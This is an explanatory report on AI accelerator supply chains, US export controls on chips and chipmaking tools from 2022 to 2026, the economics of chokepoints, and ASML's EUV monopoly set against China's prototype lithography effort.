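# Whether AI chip supply is still concentrated enough for export controls to work

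## How AI chips are made and which steps are under export control

AI accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, mainly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used, and Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to sell the more powerful accelerators to China. It also restricts China's access to the machines, parts, software and expert help it would need to make such chips itself.

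An export control works only while the buyer cannot get the same product, or a close substitute, from another supplier. For AI chips, whether the buyer can do so depends on a long production chain. Making a single accelerator involves firms in at least five countries, and at several steps one or two firms do nearly all of the world's work.

### From design to server

Nvidia designs the B300, a data-center accelerator from 2025, in California and owns no chip factory. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to place billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work as intended. The American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead the market for this software. Nvidia then sends the design files to TSMC in Taiwan, which is a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies.

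TSMC builds a chip's circuit one layer at a time on a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 millimeters across. To pattern a layer, it first coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film that comes mostly from Japanese chemical firms. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the film from a plate called a mask, or reticle, and a developing fluid then washes away part of the film, leaving the pattern. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the leading maker of lithography machines. Its older type uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometers in the most advanced models. Its newer type draws much finer lines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines.

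After lithography draws the pattern, etching machines cut it into the material underneath, and deposition machines lay down the next film of metal or insulator, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both in California, and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of this equipment. KLA, also in California, is the leading maker of inspection instruments. The wafer goes through these steps dozens of times and spends roughly three months in the factory.

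A generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once referred to a dimension on the chip. It no longer measures any one feature, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation. TSMC makes the B300 on a process in its 5 nm family.

At the end, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of processed silicon. The mask limits a die to about 26 by 33 millimeters, because the machine exposes one field of that size at a time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips grew toward this limit until the B300's generation, when the company began joining two dies into one GPU. Die size also affects yield, the share of dies that work. If defects land at random, averaging one per ten square centimeters,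 about 45% of eight-square-centimeter dies have none, compared with 67% of dies half as large. A wafer fits only about sixty of the larger dies, so a factory with a high defect rate needs many more wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, need a constant supply of data. This comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the logic dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. TSMC then uses very dense wiring to join the B300's two logic dies and eight HBM stacks into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished accelerators in servers, commonly eight to a machine, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sell the servers.

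### How American rules reach foreign-made goods

A B300 can travel from Taiwan to a data center elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States, so ordinary export law would give the US government little authority over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, has authority over goods in the United States, American goods abroad, and foreign goods with more than a small share of American content. The foreign direct product rule extends that authority to goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology.

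The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the version for AI chips in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required an American license for any item that met two conditions, whoever made it. First, the item had to be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant that was itself such a product or had a major component that was. Second, the seller had to know that the item was going to China or into something bound for China. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American etching, deposition or inspection machines, so practically every advanced chip meets the first condition. The second condition has since widened to cover the whole world, and the Bureau kept that scope when it revised its rules in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote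 Access* (2026).

The Bureau first tried this approach on a single company in 2020, when it extended the rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to produce chips for Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarizes two more versions, added in December 2024, for foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Under the 2022 rule, American citizens, residents and companies also need a license to ship or service equipment that helps China produce advanced chips, even if the equipment itself is not subject to American law.

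In theory, the United States could control the whole chain alone, but in practice it needs the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. American authority over a Dutch machine or a Korean memory stack depends on the American technology in it or used to make it, and a supplier under pressure has a reason to replace that technology. Much of the enforcement also happens abroad. A lithography machine needs spare parts and visiting engineers for years after its sale, and most of ASML's engineers are not Americans. A Taiwanese foundry has to find out who the real customer is before it manufactures a chip.

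The Bureau presented its 2022 chip controls as unilateral and promised to replace them if a multilateral regime adopted its own. The United States instead negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, and both introduced controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023. The December 2024 rules exempted countries whose policies match the American ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that differences in coverage and licensing remain, and some in Congress want to use the foreign direct product rule to remove them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, recommends extending a China-wide ban to allied equipment if the allies do not align. The MATCH Act, a 2026 bill, would give the allies 150 days to show progress before the Commerce Department stepped in, according to the think tank FDD (2026). The rule therefore also serves as a threat in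 negotiations, and how long the allies will tolerate it is a political question that market shares cannot answer.

### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The chip half of the October 2022 rule required a license for any chip that passed two thresholds at once: a rate of data transfer to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second, and a score of at least 4,800 on a measure that the Bureau later named total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

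TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bits per number)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. The newer H100 scores more than three times as high.

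At first, a chip was controlled only if it met both thresholds, so Nvidia slowed the A100's links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, left its computing speed unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 also needs a license if its density reaches 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips into the equivalent of one restricted chip.

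A lower band covers chips below these limits, and for some of them the seller may only have to notify the Bureau, which then has 25 days to decide whether to require a license. This band starts at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed for the new limits too, and its H20 falls below the band with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The same 2023 package closed another gap by requiring licenses for sales of controlled chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad.

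The other half of the 2022 rule concerns manufacturing. It put certain chipmaking machines on the control list, and it went further with what lawyers call an end-use control: any item under American jurisdiction, however ordinary, needs a license if the exporter knows that it will help make advanced chips at a factory in China. The announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the thresholds for such a factory:

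- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, with non-planar transistors (a design that rises above the silicon surface)
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

License applications for Chinese-owned factories face a presumption of denial, while the Bureau reviews those for foreign-owned factories case by case. The October 2023 rule extended the controls to more types of equipment.

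The 2022 announcement gave the aim as restricting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture certain high-end chips" with military uses. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited weapons design, including nuclear weapons, faster military decision-making, and surveillance that violates human rights. It treated AI mainly as a means to these. A year later, the Bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) kept those aims and added closing loopholes. Morrison Foerster interprets the whole series of controls more broadly, as an effort to deny Chinese companies the computing power for frontier AI models, civilian as well as military. Whether the controls work depends partly on which interpretation is used. A weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand good chips, which a determined state can probably find. Competing at the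 frontier of AI takes hundreds of thousands, so controls can miss many individual shipments and still limit China's ability to compete.

### Controls on chips and controls on tools

Chip controls cover finished accelerators and the computers that contain them. They limit how much computing power China can buy, and changes to them have visible effects within months. Tool controls cover the equipment, software and expert labor used to make chips, and they limit how much China can produce. They act slowly because factories keep running the machines they already own, but a single machine that gets through adds to output for a decade or more. Tool controls also cover the parts Chinese firms would need to build their own chipmaking machines. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the think tank CSIS that is otherwise skeptical of the policy, lists cutting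 off those parts as one of the three goals of the 2022 policy, alongside denying China chips and tools.

Buyers can also get round controls on chips more easily than controls on chipmaking equipment. CSIS points out that makers ship the equipment in small lots and that it is heavy and hard to transport, install and maintain, whereas chips are small, easy to hide and made by the million. In 2022 the Bureau forecast 1,600 additional license applications a year for advanced chips and related items, compared with 50 for the newly listed machines.

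The December 2024 rule on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) covers stacks sold separately, which a Chinese company could package with its own logic dies. Stacks already inside an accelerator fall under the thresholds for that accelerator. Like the controls on chipmaking tools, the HBM rule limits what China can produce.

| Date | Measure | Falls on |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government withholds a license for ASML to ship an EUV machine to China | Tools |
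| October 2022 | The US requires licenses for powerful accelerators and for equipment and help bound for advanced Chinese factories | Chips and tools |
| October 2023 | The US replaces the link-speed test with performance density and lists more equipment | Chips and tools |
| December 2024 | The US adds separately sold HBM, more equipment and 140 listed entities | Parts and tools |
| January–May 2025 | The US issues a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, then declines to enforce it | Chips |
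| April–August 2025 | The US requires a license for Nvidia's H20, then grants it | Chips |
| January 2026 | The US opens sales of Nvidia's H200 to China to case-by-case review | Chips |
| November 2026 | The US requires licenses for chips in data centers that give Chinese companies significant remote computing power | Chips |

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 mostly affect finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for the H200 and its equivalents. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that access to the H200 shrinks the gap in TPP between the best Nvidia GPU sold in the United States and the best one available to China from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

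The Congressional Research Service records one clear loosening of the controls on chip manufacturing in 2025. In May the Bureau began requiring licenses for sales of design software to China, and in July it dropped the requirement after Beijing agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets. In September the Bureau tightened controls by withdrawing, effective at the end of the year, the standing permission that let Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China receive American equipment. A rise in China's stock of Nvidia chips since then may therefore reflect Washington's licensing decisions, and it is weak evidence about whether the United States and its allies could still withhold the means of making them.

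## What the concentration condition requires

A buyer cut off from one supplier can almost always find another, so the effect of an export control depends on how much the other supplier can deliver, how good the product is and how soon it arrives. Controls on AI chips therefore rely on the concentration condition, which requires that a few suppliers acting together hold nearly all of an input and that the target has no adequate substitute in the relevant time. The condition consists of four tests.

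- Share: the suppliers behind the control account for nearly all of the input.
- Substitutes: what the target can make at home or buy elsewhere is too poor or too scarce for its purpose.
- Joint action: the suppliers, and the governments with authority over them, withhold the input together.
- Time: the target needs longer to replicate the input than the control needs to achieve its aim.

Making an accelerator requires every step of its production chain, so the allied suppliers (the American, Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms that hold the controlled steps) do not have to pass these four tests at every step. A step that passes all four is a chokepoint, and one chokepoint can limit China's output even if Chinese firms master the other steps. China has to replace or get around every step that the allies withhold.

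### Earlier controls on scarce inputs

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the underlying idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbors. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarizes his argument that trade can benefit both partners yet leave one far more dependent than the other, and that the less dependent partner can exploit the difference. Hirschman also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was, which economists now call the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and mostly use to measure competition between firms.

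The United States needed its allies' cooperation on export controls early in the Cold War. The Export Control Act of 1949 gave the president broad power to restrict trade with communist countries, but U.S. officials recognized that the controls would fail if the same goods were freely available elsewhere, according to a history by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors. After talks, the United States and its allies set up a coordinating committee, CoCom, and a 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to countries that did not cooperate. Congress has since stated in the U.S. Code that multilateral export controls are the most effective kind and that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

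Governments have also controlled inputs to limit activities they cannot police directly. Police can monitor sales of the chemicals that secret drug laboratories need, even though they cannot watch every laboratory. A 1988 United Nations convention committed its members to monitor these chemicals, including ephedrine for methamphetamine and acetic anhydride for heroin. Similarly, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, sets common rules for selling equipment and materials that could help a buyer build a nuclear bomb.

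*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the nuclear supply chain with the one for AI chips. Each dual-use (civilian and military) item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one firm, and these firms are all in the United States or allied territory. Several are near-monopolies that earn high margins even though other companies have tried to compete, which Belfield takes as a sign of high barriers to entry.

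On share and joint action, then, chips look easier to control than nuclear goods. But the number of manufacturers is a rough measure because it doesn't account for how much each can make. Two of an item's twenty makers may produce most of the supply. Chip controls can also tolerate more leakage than nuclear controls. A bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, so one successful purchase of the right equipment can be enough. A company at the frontier of AI needs far more than one shipment of accelerators, and it needs new ones every few years. Belfield points out that this makes chips hard to stockpile, since older chips soon lose their value.

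### Substitutes and the time to build them

American export law contains a test for substitutes. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, the Commerce Department lifts a national security control if the target country can get a comparable item in sufficient quantity from a non-American source, including its own producers. The comparison covers function, technological approach, performance, service life and ease of maintenance. The president can keep the control anyway on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the governments of the other suppliers to end the alternative supply.

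The regulation defines a sufficient quantity as the amount that would make the control "ineffective in achieving its purpose", but gives no number. For China and other countries on its list, it defines this as the amount that meets their military needs. The amount therefore depends on whether the control is aimed at a weapons laboratory or at a whole AI industry.

Buyers can also make up for slower chips by using more of them. Three chips that are each a third as fast can replace one better chip if the buyer can get them, power them and connect them without losing too much of their combined speed. Comparing Chinese and American supply therefore requires both the number of chips produced and the work each chip does, not just the best chip from each country or total unit sales.

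The legal criteria concern what is available now, so they leave out the time that a target needs to build up a new supply. The Council on Foreign Relations scholar Edward Fishman brings time in. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, gives three marks of a true chokepoint:

- A single country or a coalition of close allies has a dominant, concentrated share of the market.
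- Substitutes are unavailable in the short term.
- The holder can inflict substantial pain on the target while suffering little itself.

Fishman uses "dominant share" to mean something close to 90%. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips, China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions use the dollar. A country that leads a market without that degree of concentration has much less leverage. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13% of world imports, so a country shut out of the American market could still sell to the markets that take the other 87%. Fishman gives this as one reason American tariffs have often failed to coerce.

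A large share of supply is not enough either if the buyer can quickly replace it, as medical masks show. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China and made less than a tenth of what it needed. China curbed exports, and American shops ran out. But within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are much harder to replace, because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on them in two years, but Fishman replies that even that is a long time to remain exposed.

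Whether two years or nine is long enough depends on what the control is meant to achieve. A chokepoint that lasts five years may be enough if the United States wants a lead during a few years in which AI changes quickly, but not if it wants to keep China from ever making advanced chips.

Fishman's condition about asymmetric harm has no exact counterpart among the four tests, but it bears on joint action. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earth elements and magnets in 2024, so it can cut off supply at little expense to itself. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of just one of those elements, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. Withholding chips and chipmaking equipment, by contrast, reduces sales for firms such as Nvidia and ASML, for which China has been a large market. A supplier that loses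 a lot of revenue has reason to press its government for exceptions. China can also increase the harm to countries that impose controls by using a chokepoint of its own, as it did in 2025 with rare earth magnets. Washington dropped its control on chip design software even though American firms still led that market.

### Why the last few percent matter most

Hirschman advised small countries not to let any one great power take too large a share of their trade. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) turn that advice into a formula and find that the danger rises very steeply as one country nears full control of supply. They define a dominant country's power over a target as the loss the target would suffer if it could no longer buy the inputs the dominant country controls. The dominant country can demand no more than this loss, because the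 target would do better to refuse a higher demand and go without the inputs.

The formula begins with a target that buys an input from several foreign countries. One country, or one coalition, accounts for a share ω of that spending and then withholds its supply. The target rearranges its purchases among the remaining foreign sources. The price index of the foreign inputs, which is the cost of getting the same use out of them as before, rises by this factor:

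(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

The symbol σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers can more easily replace one country's product with another's. As σ falls toward 1, the exponent grows without limit, and losing even a minor source becomes ruinous. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, where good alternatives are hard to find. The table shows the formula's results for σ = 6 and for σ = 2, which is slightly above their figure for finance.

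| Share withheld (ω) | Share left | Price index multiplied by, if σ = 6 | Price index multiplied by, if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.82 | 20 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.51 | 100 |

If switching is fairly easy, a coalition that controls 85% of supply can raise the target's costs by 46%. At 95% control the increase is 82%, and at 99% it is 151%. The effect accelerates because the target's costs depend on how much supply remains outside the coalition. Going from 50% to 60% control removes a fifth of that supply, while going from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths.

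The same arithmetic helps a target that builds an alternative. In their less technical article, Clayton and colleagues cite Russia, which developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. They argue that this preparation helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. In their view, an alternative provider with only 10% of the market is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. They also find that a dominant power can preserve its leverage by committing to limit its use.

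The 10% figure does not apply directly to chips, because chip factories cannot expand as quickly as payment systems. Fishman describes China's cross-border payment system as a kind of insurance, designed to grow fast if the country loses access to the dollar. A chip factory with a tenth of the market would need more buildings, machines and trained staff before it could make more wafers. The formula leaves out this constraint because it assumes that the target is too small to affect world prices, so the remaining suppliers can in effect sell it as much as it wants at the old price. China is a large buyer, and the factories that might serve it have a fixed capacity in any given year.

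For the same reason, the formula describes prices and gives little information about quantities. If the price index doubles, China doesn't necessarily end up with half as many chips. It could end up with far fewer if there are none to buy at any price. The formula applies to the medium run, when firms have had time to change suppliers. Clayton and colleagues leave the time needed to build new capacity to future research, and they don't estimate σ for AI chips. A single value would fit the whole supply chain poorly, because a data center can replace one accelerator with several weaker ones more easily than a factory can replace a lithography machine.

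Because ω covers only imports, Clayton and colleagues add domestic production in a fuller version of the formula, which assumes that foreign goods replace domestic ones less easily than they replace each other. With their values for goods, if domestic producers have 4% of a country's spending on an input and all foreign supply stops, the input's overall cost rises fivefold. If domestic producers start with 40%, it rises by only 58%, even though the coalition controls every import in both cases. So complete control of a country's imports no longer gives overwhelming power over it once it has a large industry of its own. Across the whole economy, Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States had less power over China in 2019 than over any other country they chart, and they note that power is lower over large countries with vast production of their own. But their categories are broad,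 and the balance may be quite different for a narrow input such as advanced chips.

### Three aims for the controls

Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the purpose of the controls on AI chips, which have at least three possible aims. The most demanding is to deny China any frontier AI capability. A more modest aim is to keep China's total computing power far below that of the United States and its allies. The third is to keep the sources of advanced chips few enough that governments can track the chips or verify an international agreement about their use.

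Fishman describes the controls under both the Biden and Trump administrations as a strategy of attrition, meant to contain China's technological capabilities rather than change its behavior. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the objective was to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The 2022 rule's concern with nuclear weapons design is closer to a strategy of denial than one of attrition, because even small numbers of chips matter there.

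A numerical example shows how much these standards differ. Suppose the world makes 10 million H100-equivalents in a year, meaning chips with the combined rated speed of 10 million Nvidia H100s. Chinese factories make 4% of them, or 400,000, and China gets no others. Some forecasts put Huawei at roughly that scale relative to Nvidia. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. Even at the higher number, and even if its chips lose some of their rated speed in practice, China could train a frontier model with a fraction of one year's output. Denial has therefore failed, but the gap remains, because the rest of the world has added 24 times as much computing power, which it can use to run more experiments, train larger models and serve many more users.

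Whether denial works depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best models at any given time, the number of chips needed keeps growing. In 2024 Belfield estimated that training clusters grow about tenfold with each generation, from 10,000 H100s for GPT-4 to 100,000 and then a million. At a million, the 400,000 chips in the example would no longer be enough, and China would have to save up several years of production or accept a smaller model. If "frontier" instead means a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to help design a weapon, the number of chips needed shrinks. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the slowest of those rates, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. A small domestic industry could then fall further behind the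 leaders and still reach any particular dangerous ability a few years after them.

Denial therefore requires almost complete control of supply, with almost no smuggling and no remote access, and even then it may only buy time. Keeping a gap requires much less control. If China's production in the example doubled to 800,000 while the others still made 9.6 million, their output would fall from 24 times China's to 12 times. That would matter a lot to a Chinese company short of chips, but the others would still have an enormous lead.

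### Keeping chips traceable

The case for traceability comes mainly from researchers who think governments may need to halt or slow the development of dangerous AI. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset that should be actively preserved." Because a handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, inspectors could count new chips as they leave the production line. Chips that have already passed to many owners are much harder to find. Barnett thinks a spread of chipmaking to more producers would be difficult to reverse, and recommends controls on manufacturing equipment partly to prevent it.

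Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how the United States and China might check on each other. They favor tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers, because a data center may be hard to detect and better distributed training could let many small sites work together as one large one. Monitors would first locate the chips by watching factories or inspecting declared data centers, then use cameras or security features on the chips to make sure none disappeared. Keeping computing power in few countries makes this easier because fewer governments have to agree. Scher and Thiergart add that international verification might be unnecessary for a while if strong export controls and security preserved an American lead, since Washington could then regulate frontier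 development at home.

Belfield describes an initial version of such a system, in which each advanced chip would have a unique identifier and companies would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough at first: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would catch missing chips, and the last registered holder would be responsible for them. In Belfield's longer-term plan, countries would have to accept safety rules and inspections to import advanced chips, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to inspections.

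Market share is a poor guide to whether this aim is still achievable. The 400,000 Chinese chips in the example would do little harm to a tracking system if they all came from two or three declared factories that admitted inspectors. If they came from undeclared factories, they would be enough for a secret training run, however much the rest of the world produced. Smuggling also undermines tracking, because it leaves no formal record of who has the chips. A ban on sales gives buyers a reason to smuggle, so it can widen the gap in computing power while increasing the number of chips that nobody can trace.

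Controls on chipmaking tools help traceability by limiting the number of countries that can make advanced chips. But China already has factories and engineers, and a registry of allied companies would not cover the chips they produce. Only Beijing could open those factories to inspectors. Barnett recommends, at minimum, that chipmaking equipment spread only to places likely to comply with a future verification regime. Applying that standard to China requires predicting whether its government would ever agree to one.

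## ASML's EUV monopoly and China's own lithography machines

ASML, the only seller of EUV lithography machines, has never delivered one to China. But Chinese chipmakers have bought ASML's older DUV machines in large numbers. Nikon in Japan sells competing models, and in 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began building its own DUV machines. The four tests of concentration therefore give different results for EUV and DUV.

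### How an EUV machine works

The wavelength of its light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard formula gives the limit:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, is larger when the optics focus light from a wider range of angles. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the mask and the photoresist. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.3 is a good value in practice.

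Immersion machines, the most advanced kind of DUV, have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k₁ at 0.3 and 193 nm light, the smallest feature they can print in one exposure is about 43 nm. ASML's standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33, but their 13.5 nm light lowers the limit to about 12 nm. The newest model, High NA, has an NA of 0.55 and reaches about 7 nm. A factory without EUV can still get below 43 nm through multipatterning, which builds one dense layer from several exposures or from extra deposition and etching steps. Each added step takes time and creates another chance of error.

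An EUV machine makes its 13.5 nm light from tin, because no ordinary lamp or laser gives enough light at that wavelength. Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates* describes the process. The machine shoots 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second heats it to roughly 220,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light. A curved mirror called the collector gathers this light and needs replacing about once a year because tin builds up on it.

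Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the whole light path runs through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of the lenses in a DUV machine. Each mirror is coated with dozens of thin, alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, and even a good mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections about 3% is left, which is why the power of the source matters so much. The mirrors must also be so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be less than a millimeter high.

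The mask is also a mirror, with a pattern four times larger than the final one. The light falls on it in a narrow strip, so the machine has to scan. One moving platform, or stage, carries the mask past the light while another carries the wafer, and the mask moves four times as fast to keep the two aligned. ASML's current machines process 230 wafers an hour, which leaves less than 16 seconds for each wafer. In that time the wafer stage has to stop, turn and start again for sixty or more fields, with errors of at most about a nanometer.

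James Rogan, a former diplomat who owns Nvidia shares, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* (2026) that copying the individual parts is not enough, because the light source, mirrors, stages, software and measuring instruments have to work together at the required precision and speed over thousands of wafers. He expects no serious Chinese challenge for a decade or more.

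### Why the main parts have one supplier

ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, but it depends on single firms for the most difficult parts of an EUV machine. Trumpf builds the laser and Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors, both in Germany. ASML produces the light source itself, through Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013.

The market for these parts is very small. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, and a second mirror maker would have to buy the same polishing and measuring equipment as Zeiss, spend years learning to use it, and then share those few orders with Zeiss. According to a longform.social summary of its annual report, ASML says that the uniqueness and complexity of EUV parts make a second source uneconomic. Instead, it has lent Zeiss money to expand. The loans totaled €1.9 billion by the end of 2025, €470 million more than a year earlier.

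A Chinese competitor therefore has to reproduce the work of several companies without the income from selling to the world's leading chipmakers. Those chipmakers pay €170–200 million for a standard EUV machine and around €350 million for a High NA model, according to Heise's *Lithography systems*.

### How much ASML sells to China

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, including four High NA models, according to *Financial performance*, a part of its annual report. Its sales of DUV machines fell from 374 in 2024 to 279, but the decline was in simpler models. Shipments of immersion machines rose from 129 to 131, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion machines that year. It plans to increase both capacities by 30% in 2027.

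| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 44 | 48 | about 65, plus High NA |
| Immersion DUV machines | 129 | 131 | about 130 |
| China's share | 41% of machine sales | 33% of machine sales | about 20% of all sales |

The figures for China's share in 2024 and 2025 come from ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*. The share has changed a lot from quarter to quarter. It was roughly 16% of total sales in the first half of 2026 and 23% in the third quarter. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) puts mainland China's purchases in that third quarter at about €2.7 billion.

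China's falling share of ASML's sales makes it look less dependent on the company than it is. China accounted for a third of ASML's €24.5 billion in machine sales in 2025, or about €8 billion. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML expects around €9 billion from China in 2026, including servicing. China is still spending about as much as before, but its share has fallen because sales to Taiwan and South Korea have grown much faster.

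EUV machines brought in €11.6 billion of the 2025 total, none of it from China. The €8 billion from Chinese customers therefore made up more than 60% of the remaining €13 billion, which came from ASML's other machines.

### The Dutch refusal

ASML needs a Dutch government license to export EUV machines to China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered one in 2018. That year, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block such sales, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML's license expired in 2019 before the company had shipped the machine, and the Dutch government did not renew it. ASML told Reuters in 2025 that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China.

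The refusal has lasted through several Dutch and American governments, and it now costs ASML little. Huxiu reports that the company expects demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028, and that some customers are asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. If ASML can sell every EUV machine it builds, an order from China would mostly lengthen the queue. That could change if AI spending fell and ASML had unsold machines.

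The Netherlands also restricts ASML's best immersion DUV machines. The company can still sell less advanced immersion models to China, and these make up much of its business there.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year and was testing it. According to two people with knowledge of the project, the machine generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It filled almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the engineers built a much larger machine to get more power.

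Former ASML engineers, including some recently retired ones who were born in China, did much of the work. Several worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose group at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved, which have thousands of engineers working on it.

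The team took some parts from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on secondhand markets, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Two of Reuters' sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, while a camera films each desk.

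Optics are the prototype's main weakness. An institute in Changchun directed EUV light through its optical system, but the team has struggled to obtain anything comparable to Zeiss's mirrors. Secondhand parts may be enough for a prototype, but a factory that requires dozens of identical machines, with spares, needs a regular supplier.

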